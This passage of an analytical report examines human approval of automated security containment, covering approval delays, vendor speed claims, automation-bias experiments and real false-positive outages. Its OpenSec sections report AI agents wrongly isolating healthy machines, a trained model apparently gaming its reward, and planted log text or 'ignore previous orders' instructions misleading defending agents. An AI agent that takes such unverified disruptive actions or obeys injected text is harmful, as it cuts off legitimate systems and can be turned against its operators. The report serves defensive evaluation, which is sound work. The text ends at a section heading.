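Approval took 22 minutes in this case, and the analyst was probably asleep for 21 of them. A louder pager or a night shift could remove most of the delay, whereas a clearer summary of the evidence could save at most 55 seconds. If the log recorded only the times of the proposal and the decision, a manager might conclude that the analyst was slow to decide.

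The log should also record the approver's decision separately from the outcome of the action, as *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends. An approved isolation can fail because of a firewall error. If the log shows only that the isolation never happened, the failure looks like a rejection.

An average approval time can hide long waits. Suppose an organisation handles 80 requests in office hours, each within two minutes, and 20 at night, each after 90 minutes. The mean is about 20 minutes, although no request took close to that long. The median of two minutes and the 90th percentile of 90 minutes (the time within which nine in ten requests get a decision) are more informative, and splitting the requests by hour shows that the long waits occur at night. In a self-assessment for security teams, SANS asks whether anyone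 would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Splitting requests by action also helps, since one analyst may be able to approve isolating a laptop, while disabling a payment account may require finding its owner.

Leaving out requests that expire unanswered makes approvers look faster than they are, just as leaving out stopped intruders makes attackers look faster. Suppose that 12 of the 20 night requests get an answer within half an hour and the other eight expire after four hours. An analyst who drops the expired requests will report that nobody waited longer than 30 minutes. Counting them as waits of more than four hours puts the 90th percentile above four hours.

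### Why time to contain is a poor substitute

ReliaQuest (2026) announced that organisations using AI and automation can contain threats within four minutes, compared with up to 16 hours with manual effort. A year earlier, ReliaQuest's *Speed of cyber-attacks increased in 2024* gave the times as three minutes and 6.3 hours. The copy of the 2026 announcement on a press-release service, *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (ReliaQuest, 2026), words an executive's quotation differently from the copy on the company's own site.

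| Announcement | With automation | Without automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "as little as 3 minutes" | 6.3 hours |
| 2026, main text | "within 4 minutes" | "up to 16 hours" |
| 2026, executive's quotation, company site | Four minutes on average | "16 hours on average" |
| 2026, executive's quotation, press-release service | Four minutes on average | "up to 16 hours on average" |

An average of 16 hours is very different from a maximum of 16 hours, since the average could be two hours even if the slowest case took 16. The 2025 comparison has a similar problem because it seems to set a best result ("as little as") against an ordinary one (6.3 hours).

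Whichever wording is right, the announcements don't specify when timing starts or how much of the manual time is spent on approval. In an office with no night shift, an alert that arrives at 5 p.m. and is first read at 9 a.m. has waited 16 hours before anyone could propose an action for approval.

The automated and manual cases may not be comparable either. Suppose a SOC has 80 simple cases that take an hour each by hand and 20 hard ones that take 20 hours each, for an average of 4.8 hours. If it automates the simple cases and they now take four minutes each, the average for manual cases rises to 20 hours although nobody has slowed down. Comparing 4 minutes with 20 hours in a press release would overstate the saving, which is 56 minutes per simple case. A similar shift, or a change of definition, could explain why ReliaQuest's manual figure grew two and a half times in a year. A fairer test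 would randomly assign cases of one kind of alert, such as credential theft on a laptop, to automatic or manual containment.

Older figures also do not show how long approval takes. In a 2019 CrowdStrike survey of 1,900 senior IT professionals, organisations needed an average of 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain an incident, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* adds that containment took 31 of those hours after detection. Approval could account for most of the 31 hours or only a few minutes.

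A recent attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, shows that containment can take a long time for reasons other than approval. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take control of its ticketing system, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response and needed another nine to contain it. The team spent part of those 19 hours drawing up a containment plan, and its volunteers had to assemble in person.

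Teams can also respond much faster while keeping human approval. Mohsin and colleagues found that an AI assistant called CyberAlly cut response times by over 60%, mainly by correlating logs, opening tickets and suggesting explanations. Some actions, such as restarting a service, still needed approval. But analysts gave the assistant more freedom as they came to trust it, so part of the gain may have come from actions it took alone. Analysts also had to reverse some of its blocks.

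### What researchers have measured

Published measurements of approval latency are very rare. Researchers who build automated defences tend to stop measuring just before approval begins. *SENTINEL-RL* reports an "end-to-end" latency of 6.33 seconds, but this covers only the time from the warning sign until a recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. The system spends 60% of that time waiting for a language model to write the explanation. *AIR* (2026), which measures how quickly AI agents detect and repair their own harmful actions, cautions that such measurements are not comparable with time to contain, which organisations record for each incident and is often days or months.

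In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) write that human decisions and approval workflows "typically dominate total incident response time". They cite no source for this, and they measured only how long language models took to analyse logs. Even the slowest model needed less than two minutes for each five-minute stretch of an attack. The attack came from an exercise in which human defenders revoked certificates, disabled an account and restarted a domain controller during the attack. Timing the defenders' decisions would have tested the claim, but Cadet and colleagues used the defenders' actions only to score the models' recommendations.

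Badlani and Bansal, who argue that decisions now delay the response, don't give a measured approval time either. They cite a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 practitioners whose organisations received an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed. If that is typical, many attacks never lead to a request for approval. The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares human review with automatic containment, but its review delay is an assumption.

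*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment on suspicious e-mails that comes closest to measuring an approver's reading time. Security analysts spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each malicious e-mail when they could see an AI agent's verdict, and 1.9 minutes when they worked without the agent. (Bono's table labels these figures as seconds, but its figures for the whole queue add up only if they are minutes.) The analysts were already at work and had the evidence in front of them. If checking a proposed containment takes about as long, almost all of an approval that takes hours must be waiting.

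Approval takes up a larger share of the response time as the other steps get faster, so Ontinue's complaint that approval is a bottleneck is most convincing for organisations that have already automated their investigations. For other organisations, the queue of unread alerts is probably a better place to start.

### Where approval falls in response targets

Two security companies have published targets that many organisations measure themselves against. Neither target gives approval a limit of its own.

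| Target | Detection | Assessment | Response | Room for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule | Within 1 minute | A human analyst assesses the activity within 10 minutes | Isolation or remediation within 60 minutes | Between the assessment and the 60th minute |
| Sysdig's 555 benchmark | 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 more minutes | Within the last 5 minutes |

According to CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”*, the company developed its rule with "key organizations" so that defenders could act before an intruder broke out. If all three limits run from the same moment, a team that finishes its assessment in ten minutes has 50 left for approval and execution. The one-hour limit was reasonable when CrowdStrike's average breakout time was nearly two hours. With the 2025 average of 29 minutes, a team that used the full hour would isolate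 the first machine at least half an hour after the intruder had moved to another.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that the company had used the rule to set its own standard and concluded that "1-10-60 is kind of dead". The company is now moving away from breakout time as well, and its executives are still debating what to use instead. The alternatives Columbus lists include stage clocks, which time each step of the response separately. These would show how long approval takes if organisations treated it as a stage.

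Sysdig's *The 555 Benchmark for Cloud Detection and Response* (2023) gives defenders of cloud services five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to correlate the evidence and understand what is happening, and five minutes to respond. It bases these limits on Sysdig's finding that attackers take less than ten minutes on average to carry out an attack once they have found a target they can exploit. The limits add up to ten minutes and five seconds, so a team that only just met them would often finish after the attacker.

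Sysdig revised the benchmark in 2026 with AI-assisted attacks in mind, in *Refreshing the 555 Benchmark for Cloud Detection and Response*. On its current page, *555 benchmark*, the company keeps the limits of five seconds, five minutes and five minutes, and warns that attackers now exploit some newly disclosed flaws within minutes.

A person can approve containment within the benchmark, but only just. At QNET, sending the command and waiting for it to take effect took 26 seconds, which would leave four and a half minutes of Sysdig's response time. If reading the evidence takes 2.8 minutes, as in Bono's experiment, the approver must open the request within about 100 seconds. An analyst at a desk can do that, but one who is asleep or in a meeting probably can't.

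Companies can also meet a time target by choosing a convenient endpoint for the measurement. Computer Weekly's *Sysdig* reports Sysdig's claim that mature security teams initiate a response within 3.5 minutes on average. Initiating a response could mean isolating a machine or just asking someone to approve the isolation.

### What approvers catch

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the approver makes better decisions than the software would alone. Psychologists call people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error it produces. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy server, and an error of omission when they miss a problem the software didn't flag. Approvers can also distrust the software too much and reject a containment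 that would have stopped a real intruder.

Bono tested all three with 167 professional analysts. Each used screenshots, message text and lists of links to judge 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts with short explanations, and Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third saw no verdicts but received the e-mails in the agent's order of priority, without knowing it.

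The agent had judged every e-mail in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes by reversing its verdict on some e-mails and attaching a plausible explanation taken from a similar message. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless e-mail with the verdict "malicious" and one malicious e-mail with the verdict "harmless".

| E-mail and verdict | Analysts' answer | With the agent | Without AI |
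|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious; the agent is right | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless; the agent says malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless; the agent is right | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious; the agent says harmless | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The analysts deferred to the agent when it called an e-mail harmless. They missed 46% of the malicious e-mails it had cleared, while analysts working alone missed 17%. Bono therefore recommends letting the agent close reports it judges harmless without showing them to anyone, as the product already does. This saves a lot of time, because almost nine in ten reported e-mails are harmless. But the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and these would be missed if nobody saw the reports. A team could keep some of that protection by having analysts check a random sample without seeing the agent's verdict.

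The "malicious" verdicts matter more for containment, because they lead to proposals to act. Bono concludes that analysts didn't accept these verdicts without checking, because they spent longer on malicious e-mails and accepted false accusations only slightly more often than the group without AI. The difference was six percentage points, but with about 50 analysts in each group and one false accusation per analyst, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points fewer to 25 points more. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out considerable deference either.

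Even without any deference, the analysts were weak approvers, because they accepted more than half of the false accusations. If software proposed 100 containments and 80 were justified, approvers with the analysts' error rates would stop 9 of the 20 mistakes. They would also reject about 10 of the justified containments, leaving those intruders connected. In the earlier example of 100 laptops, 99 of them compromised, the same approvers would have a 46% chance of catching the one mistake and would reject about 12 correct isolations.

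Real approvers would probably do better than that. Bono's analysts expected one "malicious" verdict in five to be wrong, and people who expected one in a hundred would presumably reject fewer. The analysts were also outsiders who couldn't phone the recipient or ask whether Microsoft was expecting an invoice, and much of the case for approval depends on that kind of local knowledge. However, the invented mistakes may make approvers look better than they are. A real agent is most likely to be wrong about e-mails that also look malicious to people, and those mistakes would be harder to catch than verdicts Bono reversed at will.

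Even a skilled analyst's approval adds less when the analyst and the AI agent make the same mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, though it attributes these ranges only to "SOC operational data". The AI agent it tested detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. If their mistakes were independent, an analyst who rejects 75% of false alarms would cut the share that gets through from 27% to about 7%. But the analyst usually reads the same logs as the agent, and an engineer repairing a database at night can look like an intruder to both.

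### Deference outside security

Few experiments have tested how analysts respond to AI recommendations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few studies of how confidence scores and similar signals affect the decision to escalate an alert. Bono's analysts were judging e-mails, not deciding whether to disconnect a server. Similar experiments have a longer history in medicine, where results vary widely.

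*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating attached, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If security analysts behave similarly, a SOC that leaves its night shift to junior staff is relying on the approvers most likely to accept a wrong AI recommendation at the time it most needs good ones.

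The effect was much smaller among pathologists. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants performed better overall with AI, but that in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them into a mistake they probably wouldn't have made alone. Time pressure, which approvers in a SOC nearly always face, didn't make these mistakes more frequent, though the sample contained few of them. It did seem to make them worse, since hurried participants moved closer to the AI's wrong answer.

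Some people are instead too reluctant to follow AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice in only 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. An organisation can't assume that its approvers will lean towards approval, and intruders benefit if approvers lean towards rejection.

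These results probably differ largely because of the task and the design of the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Many approval screens could easily create the same problem, for instance by letting an analyst approve with one click but requiring a written reason for a rejection.

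Explanations are a less dependable remedy for over-reliance than they seem. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it, and they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. This fits what Banstola and colleagues saw in their university SOC, where they presented the agent's evidence in the form analysts would have produced themselves and later added screenshots of every page it had looked up. Analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90% of cases. That could reflect good work by the agent, deference by the analysts or both, because the reuse rate doesn't show what analysts do when the output is wrong.

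People also rely less on an AI if they have to commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. A SOC could hide the proposed action until the approver has judged the evidence, but each decision would then take longer. The delay may be acceptable for a payment server but not for a laptop.

### Why a speed target needs an accuracy check

A manager who reads that intruders move beyond the first compromised machine in half an hour might order approvers to decide 90% of requests within one minute. If reading the evidence properly takes nearly three minutes, approvers can meet the target only by not reading it properly. Approving everything is then the quickest option, because they usually have to explain a rejection.

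Overall accuracy doesn't reveal which approvers accept requests without checking them. If 95% of the software's proposals are correct, an approver who accepts every request after five seconds is also right 95% of the time. One who reads everything and performs like the analysts in Bono's experiment accepts 88% of the correct proposals and rejects 46% of the mistaken ones, and is right only 86% of the time. The careful approver looks worse on both speed and accuracy, even though the careless one never stops a wrongful containment and adds only a five-second delay.

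The manager therefore needs to know both how many mistaken proposals approvers reject and how many correct ones they accept. If the logs show that approvers regularly decide within seconds of opening a request, or never open the evidence, that is an early sign that they aren't checking the proposals. But a quick decision isn't always careless, since an analyst who has just investigated the machine may recognise the request at once.

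Planted requests are a more direct test. The organisation sends an approver a proposal it knows to be wrong, blocks the action from running, and records the answer. Ten such tests are enough to identify an approver who never reads the requests, because someone who catches half of all mistakes has about one chance in a thousand of missing all ten. Some tests should use evidence from past attacks, where approval is the right answer, so that an approver can't pass by rejecting everything. The software should also withdraw any pending test when a real alert arrives, to avoid delaying the response.

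## How often automated containment is wrong and what it costs

Approvers miss many of the software's mistakes, so even an organisation that requires approval depends heavily on how often the software picks the wrong machine or account. People who want the software to act before a human approves assume that it nearly always picks the right one and that its occasional errors do little harm. Vendors seldom publish figures that would test either assumption. The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a simulation, and most of the evidence on harm comes from accounts of particular failures.

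### Language models with the power to contain

In *OpenSec* (2026), Jarrod Barnes of Arc Intelligence tested what AI agents do when they can carry out containment as well as recommend it. In a simulated intrusion, one language model plays the intruder and another defends. The intruder sends a phishing e-mail, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to copy it out. It can choose between some variants but can't change the order of the stages.

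The defending model has 15 steps. In each one it can search the logs, read an alert or an e-mail, isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. The intruder keeps advancing while the model works, and every episode includes planted text meant to mislead it. A program then compares what the model contained with what it should have contained, giving no credit for containment that the model only recommends in its report.

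Barnes first ran four models through 40 episodes each. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) adds four more models, which are in the lower half of the table.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Wrong actions per correct action | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 0.42 | 9.0 |
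| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 0.44 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 0.44 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 0.21 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 0.69 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 0.79 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 0.39 | 9.8 |

Among the first four models, the share of episodes with a wrongful containment ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2, which also acted earliest. The later models' results don't fit the explanation that acting early causes these errors. GPT-5.2 Codex acted almost as early as GPT-5.2 and erred in 24 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited until nearly the tenth step and erred in 37.

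The table uses the figures on Barnes's website. A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 gives higher figures for the first four models, with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 90% and 97% for the other three. The lower figures are probably a revision, because the OpenSec (2026) leaderboard, dated six days later, also attributes them to the paper. With only 40 episodes, the margin of error is wide. For the figures in the table, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2.

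### What the OpenSec rate measures

In OpenSec, the models contained at least one thing they shouldn't have in 45% to 97.5% of episodes, usually alongside something they should have. Every episode contained a real attack, so Barnes is wrong to introduce these as "episodes they should have left alone". Barnes also reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted. OpenSec never tested whether a model would leave a healthy network alone, so its rates can't predict what an agent would do with a queue of mostly harmless alerts.

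The error rate is lower when counted by action instead of by episode. The first four models took between 0.42 and 0.45 wrong actions for each correct one, so about 30% of their containment actions hit the wrong target. Across all eight models, the share ranges from 17% to 44%, and even 17% would be far too high for an agent that isolates servers without human approval.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks more careful than GPT-5.2 mainly because it often contained nothing. In 15 of its 40 episodes, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and submitted a report without containing anything, and the intruder reached exfiltration every time. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it made a wrongful containment in 18 (72%), so most of its advantage over GPT-5.2 disappears when only those episodes are counted.

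Barnes thinks the models err because they act before checking. He measured how often each model had found trusted evidence about a target before containing it, and the share ranged from 27% to 72%. GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the machine that the scenario sets aside for lateral movement, and blocked harmless domains with names like "billing" and "hr-portal". Barnes attributes this to habits from training. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked most often of the eight models and still erred in 37 episodes, so checking was not enough to prevent errors. Some of GPT-5.2's errors may also be more reasonable than they look, since a human defender might deliberately isolate an intruder's likely next target.

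Several features of the test could have made the models perform worse than they would in a well-designed product. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. Barnes capped each answer at 600 tokens, a few hundred words, and at least two of the Claude models had no room to reason before answering. No human analysts took the test, so nobody knows whether analysts would have done better.

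Barnes also tried to reduce these errors through training. He rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for correct containment and penalised it for wrongful containment, but not for letting the intruder escape. The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes and made a mistake in 70%. He suspects it learned that frequent containment earned more reward than the capped penalties took away. The experiment at least shows that designers have to choose how to weigh wrongful containment against letting an intruder escape.

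OpenSec measures time in steps, which have no fixed length in minutes. In one pair of episodes that Barnes illustrates, GPT-5.2 began containment while the intruder was still using the stolen credentials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began after the intruder had reached the data. Sonnet 4.5 traded speed for caution, but the test can't show whether its extra investigation would have taken ten seconds or ten minutes.

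### Results with newer models

All eight models date from February 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested some of the newer models on 31 questions from a public exercise that Splunk published in 2017. In the exercise, analysts search the logs of a fictional company to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97.8% correctly.

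These scores probably overstate the models' ability. The exercise has been public for nine years, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could produce many of the answers without looking at the logs. For 23 of the questions, the models also received findings from earlier questions. More important for containment, the models had nothing to isolate, and wrong answers had no consequences. The models tested in OpenSec also recognised the real attack, but they had trouble deciding what else to cut off.

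More investigation doesn't reliably help either. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the budget of a cheaper model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, it made almost 500 more tool calls and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%.

*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models a harder job. For each of ten compromised cloud servers, the models received a copy of the disk and the alerts from the server's security software, and had to find everything the intruder had done and plan the repair. No model completed both detection and repair for any server. The models could find what the alerts pointed to but struggled with intrusions that had raised no alert. An agent with this weakness might isolate the right machine and then declare it clean too early.

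Figures from real networks are scarcer. Security Point Break (2026) reports 120 days of results for a Microsoft agent that raises alerts about activity other detectors may have missed. Of 1,088 graded alerts from 208 organisations, 80.1% were correct. For alerts about the first stage of an attack, where containment would do most good, 72.9% were correct. Isolating a machine after each of these early alerts would have been a mistake more than a quarter of the time. However, Microsoft uses the agent to raise alerts, and the figures come from GPT-4.1, an old model. The agent also took a median of 28 minutes per incident, almost exactly the average breakout time for 2025.

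An overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of alert. The agent in *SIR-Bench* correctly dismissed 83% of harmless alerts about badly configured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files, because the logs recorded little of what happened inside each machine. A customer who let it isolate machines over suspicious files would be using it where it is least accurate, which is a good reason to grant permission one kind of alert at a time, as Hutchins does with credential theft.

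### What "99.99% confidence" could mean

Microsoft's two published thresholds for attack disruption, 99% and 99.99%, are far stricter than anything these agents achieved. Microsoft describes the higher figure only as confidence that an attack is present, which could be read in at least three ways.

The 99.99% figure might be precision, the share of disruptions that are correct. One disruption in 10,000 would then be wrong. Microsoft says it disrupts 35,000 incidents a month, so if all of them involved automatic containment, the system would make three or four mistakes a month across all its customers. At 99% precision, it could make 350.

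The figure might instead be the share of harmless cases that the system leaves alone. That would allow many more errors, because harmless cases vastly outnumber attacks. If the system examines a million harmless cases a day and leaves 99.99% of them alone, it wrongly contains 100. If it also stops 50 real attacks that day, two-thirds of its 150 containments are mistakes.

Confusing these two readings is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare the target is. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how well an intrusion detection system can perform. The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives a simple case. If 1% of traffic is malicious and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both malicious and harmless traffic, it flags 0.9%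 of all traffic rightly and 9.9% wrongly, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

A third possibility is that 99.99% is the software's own estimate of the probability of an attack. That would fit Microsoft's wording best. Such an estimate can be miscalibrated. If the software is wrong in one of every 200 cases that it scores at 99.99%, its accuracy in those cases is 99.5%.

The 99% threshold refers to precision, the most useful of the three measures for a customer. But Microsoft decides which detections were correct partly by using machine learning and correlating signals across its products. Although specialists also classify incidents, some of a detector's mistakes could be counted as correct if the software that helps check it is prone to the same errors.

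A system can be right every time it detects an attack and still contain the wrong machines or accounts. Every OpenSec episode included an attack, so a system that only had to recognise one would have scored 100%, but the models still contained the wrong targets. Customers need to know what share of the contained machines and accounts were really compromised, and Microsoft's two percentages don't clearly give that figure.

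### Errors that reached real networks

The documented failures mostly involve ordinary detection rules and lists of known files. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because few companies publish counts of both correct and wrong actions, and a single wrongly isolated laptop rarely makes the news. In several cases, the software quarantined a file (moved it where it couldn't run) without isolating the machine. Quarantine is a narrower action, but it can also take a machine offline.

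On 2 February 2026, an outside supplier's list misclassified a harmless file, and security software from SentinelOne began raising false alerts around the world. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) records that some machines were also quarantined from the network where customers had turned on automatic enforcement. The mistake therefore interrupted work for some of these customers, while those without automatic enforcement received only false alerts. The company posted its first notice at 17:10 UTC and declared the problem over at 21:00.

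That favours approval, but in a similar case approvers might not have helped. One New Year's Day, a Microsoft update flagged a legitimate file from N-able, whose software manages computers remotely, and SentinelOne's software then cut off machines that held the file. Mechdyne's *Rapid response to security incident* describes how the company's technicians began investigating within minutes but couldn't tell whether the alert was false or somebody had tampered with N-able's software. They chose to keep the machines offline until N-able confirmed that the file was genuine. Technicians asked to approve the isolation with the same information would quite possibly have done so.

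Mechdyne also reports that other security tools followed Microsoft's lead. This weakens the common safeguard of requiring matching signals from two products before containing an important system. If one product takes its verdict from the other, or both use the same list of bad files, their agreement adds little evidence.

Many of the errors followed a change to legitimate software. In November 2025, Liongard, which makes tools for managed service providers, added a network scanner to its program. Intruders use the same scanner. According to Liongard's *Incident Review* (2025), several security products treated it as a hacking tool, and some machines lost their network connection. In June 2025, a new Windows compatibility script set off a Bitdefender rule written for a family of malware. According to N-able's *Known Issue* (2026), SentinelOne's AI engine flagged the login window and other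 parts of macOS as malware after Apple updated the system in July 2026. A detector can therefore have an excellent record for months and fail right after another company's update, and a supervised trial that ends before the update won't reveal the problem.

Haste can cause errors too. In spring 2026, attackers broke into a support system at DigiCert, which issues the certificates that computers use to check websites and software, and obtained the means to sign malware. Notebookcheck reports that Microsoft quickly released detections for the misused certificates but made them too broad, so Defender also flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates. Administrators found trusted certificates missing from some Windows systems, according to *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026). However, testing the detections for longer before release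 would have left customers exposed for longer.

### What makes an error expensive

Security software made widespread errors in 2010 and 2025 by mistaking activity by svchost.exe, an essential Windows program, for malware, but only the first error stopped machines that people urgently needed. In 2010, antivirus software from McAfee disabled computers running Windows XP. Emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries, according to eWEEK's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, and Fox News (2015) reports that Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. Microsoft Defender made the 2025 error. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) describes repeated notifications and webcams that may have stopped working.

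McAfee estimated that the 2010 error affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. That small share included hospitals and police forces. The percentage of customers affected is a poor measure of harm unless it also accounts for what their machines were doing.

At the other extreme, disabling an account may do no harm because nobody uses it. In *Level up your defense*, a Microsoft employee, eyalh (2025), examined accounts that attack disruption had disabled, many of them at schools and universities. In one example, 44% were still disabled two weeks later, apparently because nobody needed them. Microsoft considered these accounts compromised, so the figure doesn't measure how often the software errs, but it suggests that wrongly disabling a forgotten account would do almost no harm.

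Wrongly isolating many systems at once can also make each one take longer to restore. If software wrongly isolates one laptop, the help desk can release it and lend the employee another. If it isolates 500, the help desk can't keep up, and the last employee may wait all day for a five-minute repair. Mistakes with accounts can also affect many users at once. In April 2025, Microsoft mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens and then invalidated them. According to SOCRadar, this produced false alerts about leaked passwords over five hours and locked users out at many organisations, although Microsoft said that only a small percentage of users were affected. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that users also received conflicting explanations from Microsoft, which probably made it harder to decide which accounts were safe to unlock.

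Restoring machines that a faulty rule has disabled can take much longer than correcting the rule. On 20 May 2026, Defender quarantined part of Datto RMM, a program that IT providers use to manage clients' computers remotely. Kaseya's *Datto RMM* (2026) shows that Microsoft corrected the detection within about six and a half hours of the first notice. But Microsoft had no automated way to restore the quarantined file, so staff had to repair each machine by hand. IsDown's *Datto RMM* (2026), a page from a service that tracks outages, lists the incident as open for 306 hours, almost 13 days. Defender disrupted the same program again on 29 June. Kaseya lists that incident as ending five and a half hours after it began, but affected machines again needed manual repair.

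During the Datto incidents, the computers could still work, but their administrators lost the tool they would normally have used to manage and fix them. McAfee's customers had a similar problem. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the update system had quickly spread a faulty update but couldn't undo it, because the affected machines had lost their network connection.

Modern isolation usually avoids this by keeping the link to the security service open, but if that link fails, someone has to go to the machine. SonicWall's *SentinelOne (S1): Manually Restore Network Connectivity* instructs a person at the isolated computer to type in a passphrase and several commands, then restart it. That is a nuisance in an office, but it could take a day if the machine is in an unstaffed branch 300 kilometres away. Microsoft promises that customers can undo every automatic disruption,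 but the outage could still be long, and the promise doesn't cover files that Microsoft's antivirus software quarantines.

Reversing a mistaken containment action doesn't always undo its effects. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that some users believed the false alarm and reinstalled their operating systems. Correcting the false alarm could not restore any data they had failed to back up. Staff may also need to check manually that an interrupted payment didn't go through twice.

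Exclusion lists, which are meant to spare the most important systems, can also fail. In April 2026, Kaseya found that one of its antivirus products could briefly run before loading the customer's settings. Kaseya's *Datto AV* (2026) warns that the product could then quarantine files that those settings would normally allow. An organisation should test its exclusions on a machine that is starting up as well as on one that is already running.

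### Shutdowns during real attacks

Companies sometimes shut down their own systems during an attack before they know how far the intruder has got. These shutdowns show what it costs to stop systems far more important than an office laptop. They don't count as wrongful containment by the software, because the attack is real and people usually make the decision.

The best-known example is the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 ransomware struck the operator's business computers, and the company halted the pipeline to keep the attack from reaching the computers that control it. It began restarting the pipeline five days later. By then, many gas stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel, partly because worried drivers were filling up early.

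The shutdown may have been the right choice, because the company couldn't be sure that the control systems were safe. The full five days can't be used as an estimate for a false alarm, because Colonial also had a real intruder to deal with. But a company whose software stopped a pipeline by mistake still couldn't restart it immediately. Its engineers would first have to confirm that there was no attack, as Mechdyne's technicians did before reconnecting ordinary computers, and then restart the equipment safely.

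### Outages that an attacker provokes

These accidents were all unintentional, but Barnes warns that some attackers will try to get defensive agents to disconnect healthy systems. An attacker who succeeds causes an outage without having to break into the disconnected system.

OpenSec estimates how susceptible the models were to planted text by counting the episodes in which a model read such text and then used a name or address from it in one of its own commands. Crude instructions to ignore previous orders succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes. Text that resembled a security advisory or an ordinary log entry succeeded in 15% to 45%, depending on the model. Some of these commands may only have been searches, so the figures may overstate how often planted text led to containment. It is still worrying that Claude Opus 4.6, which made a wrongful containment in all but one episode, was also the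 model most easily misled by realistic text.

Fixed rules can't be persuaded, but an intruder who controls a machine can get it isolated by deliberately doing whatever a rule is set to detect. The intruder usually loses their own access as a result, so the tactic is reasonable for sabotage but poor for theft.

If attackers can trigger containment deliberately, an organisation should also estimate the cost of errors differently. Accidental containment affects whichever machines run the misjudged file, and most of those will be ordinary laptops. An attacker would choose a target such as the payment server at the busiest hour of the year. The average cost of past accidents is therefore a poor guide for any system that somebody would gain by stopping.

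## Weighing delay against wrongful containment

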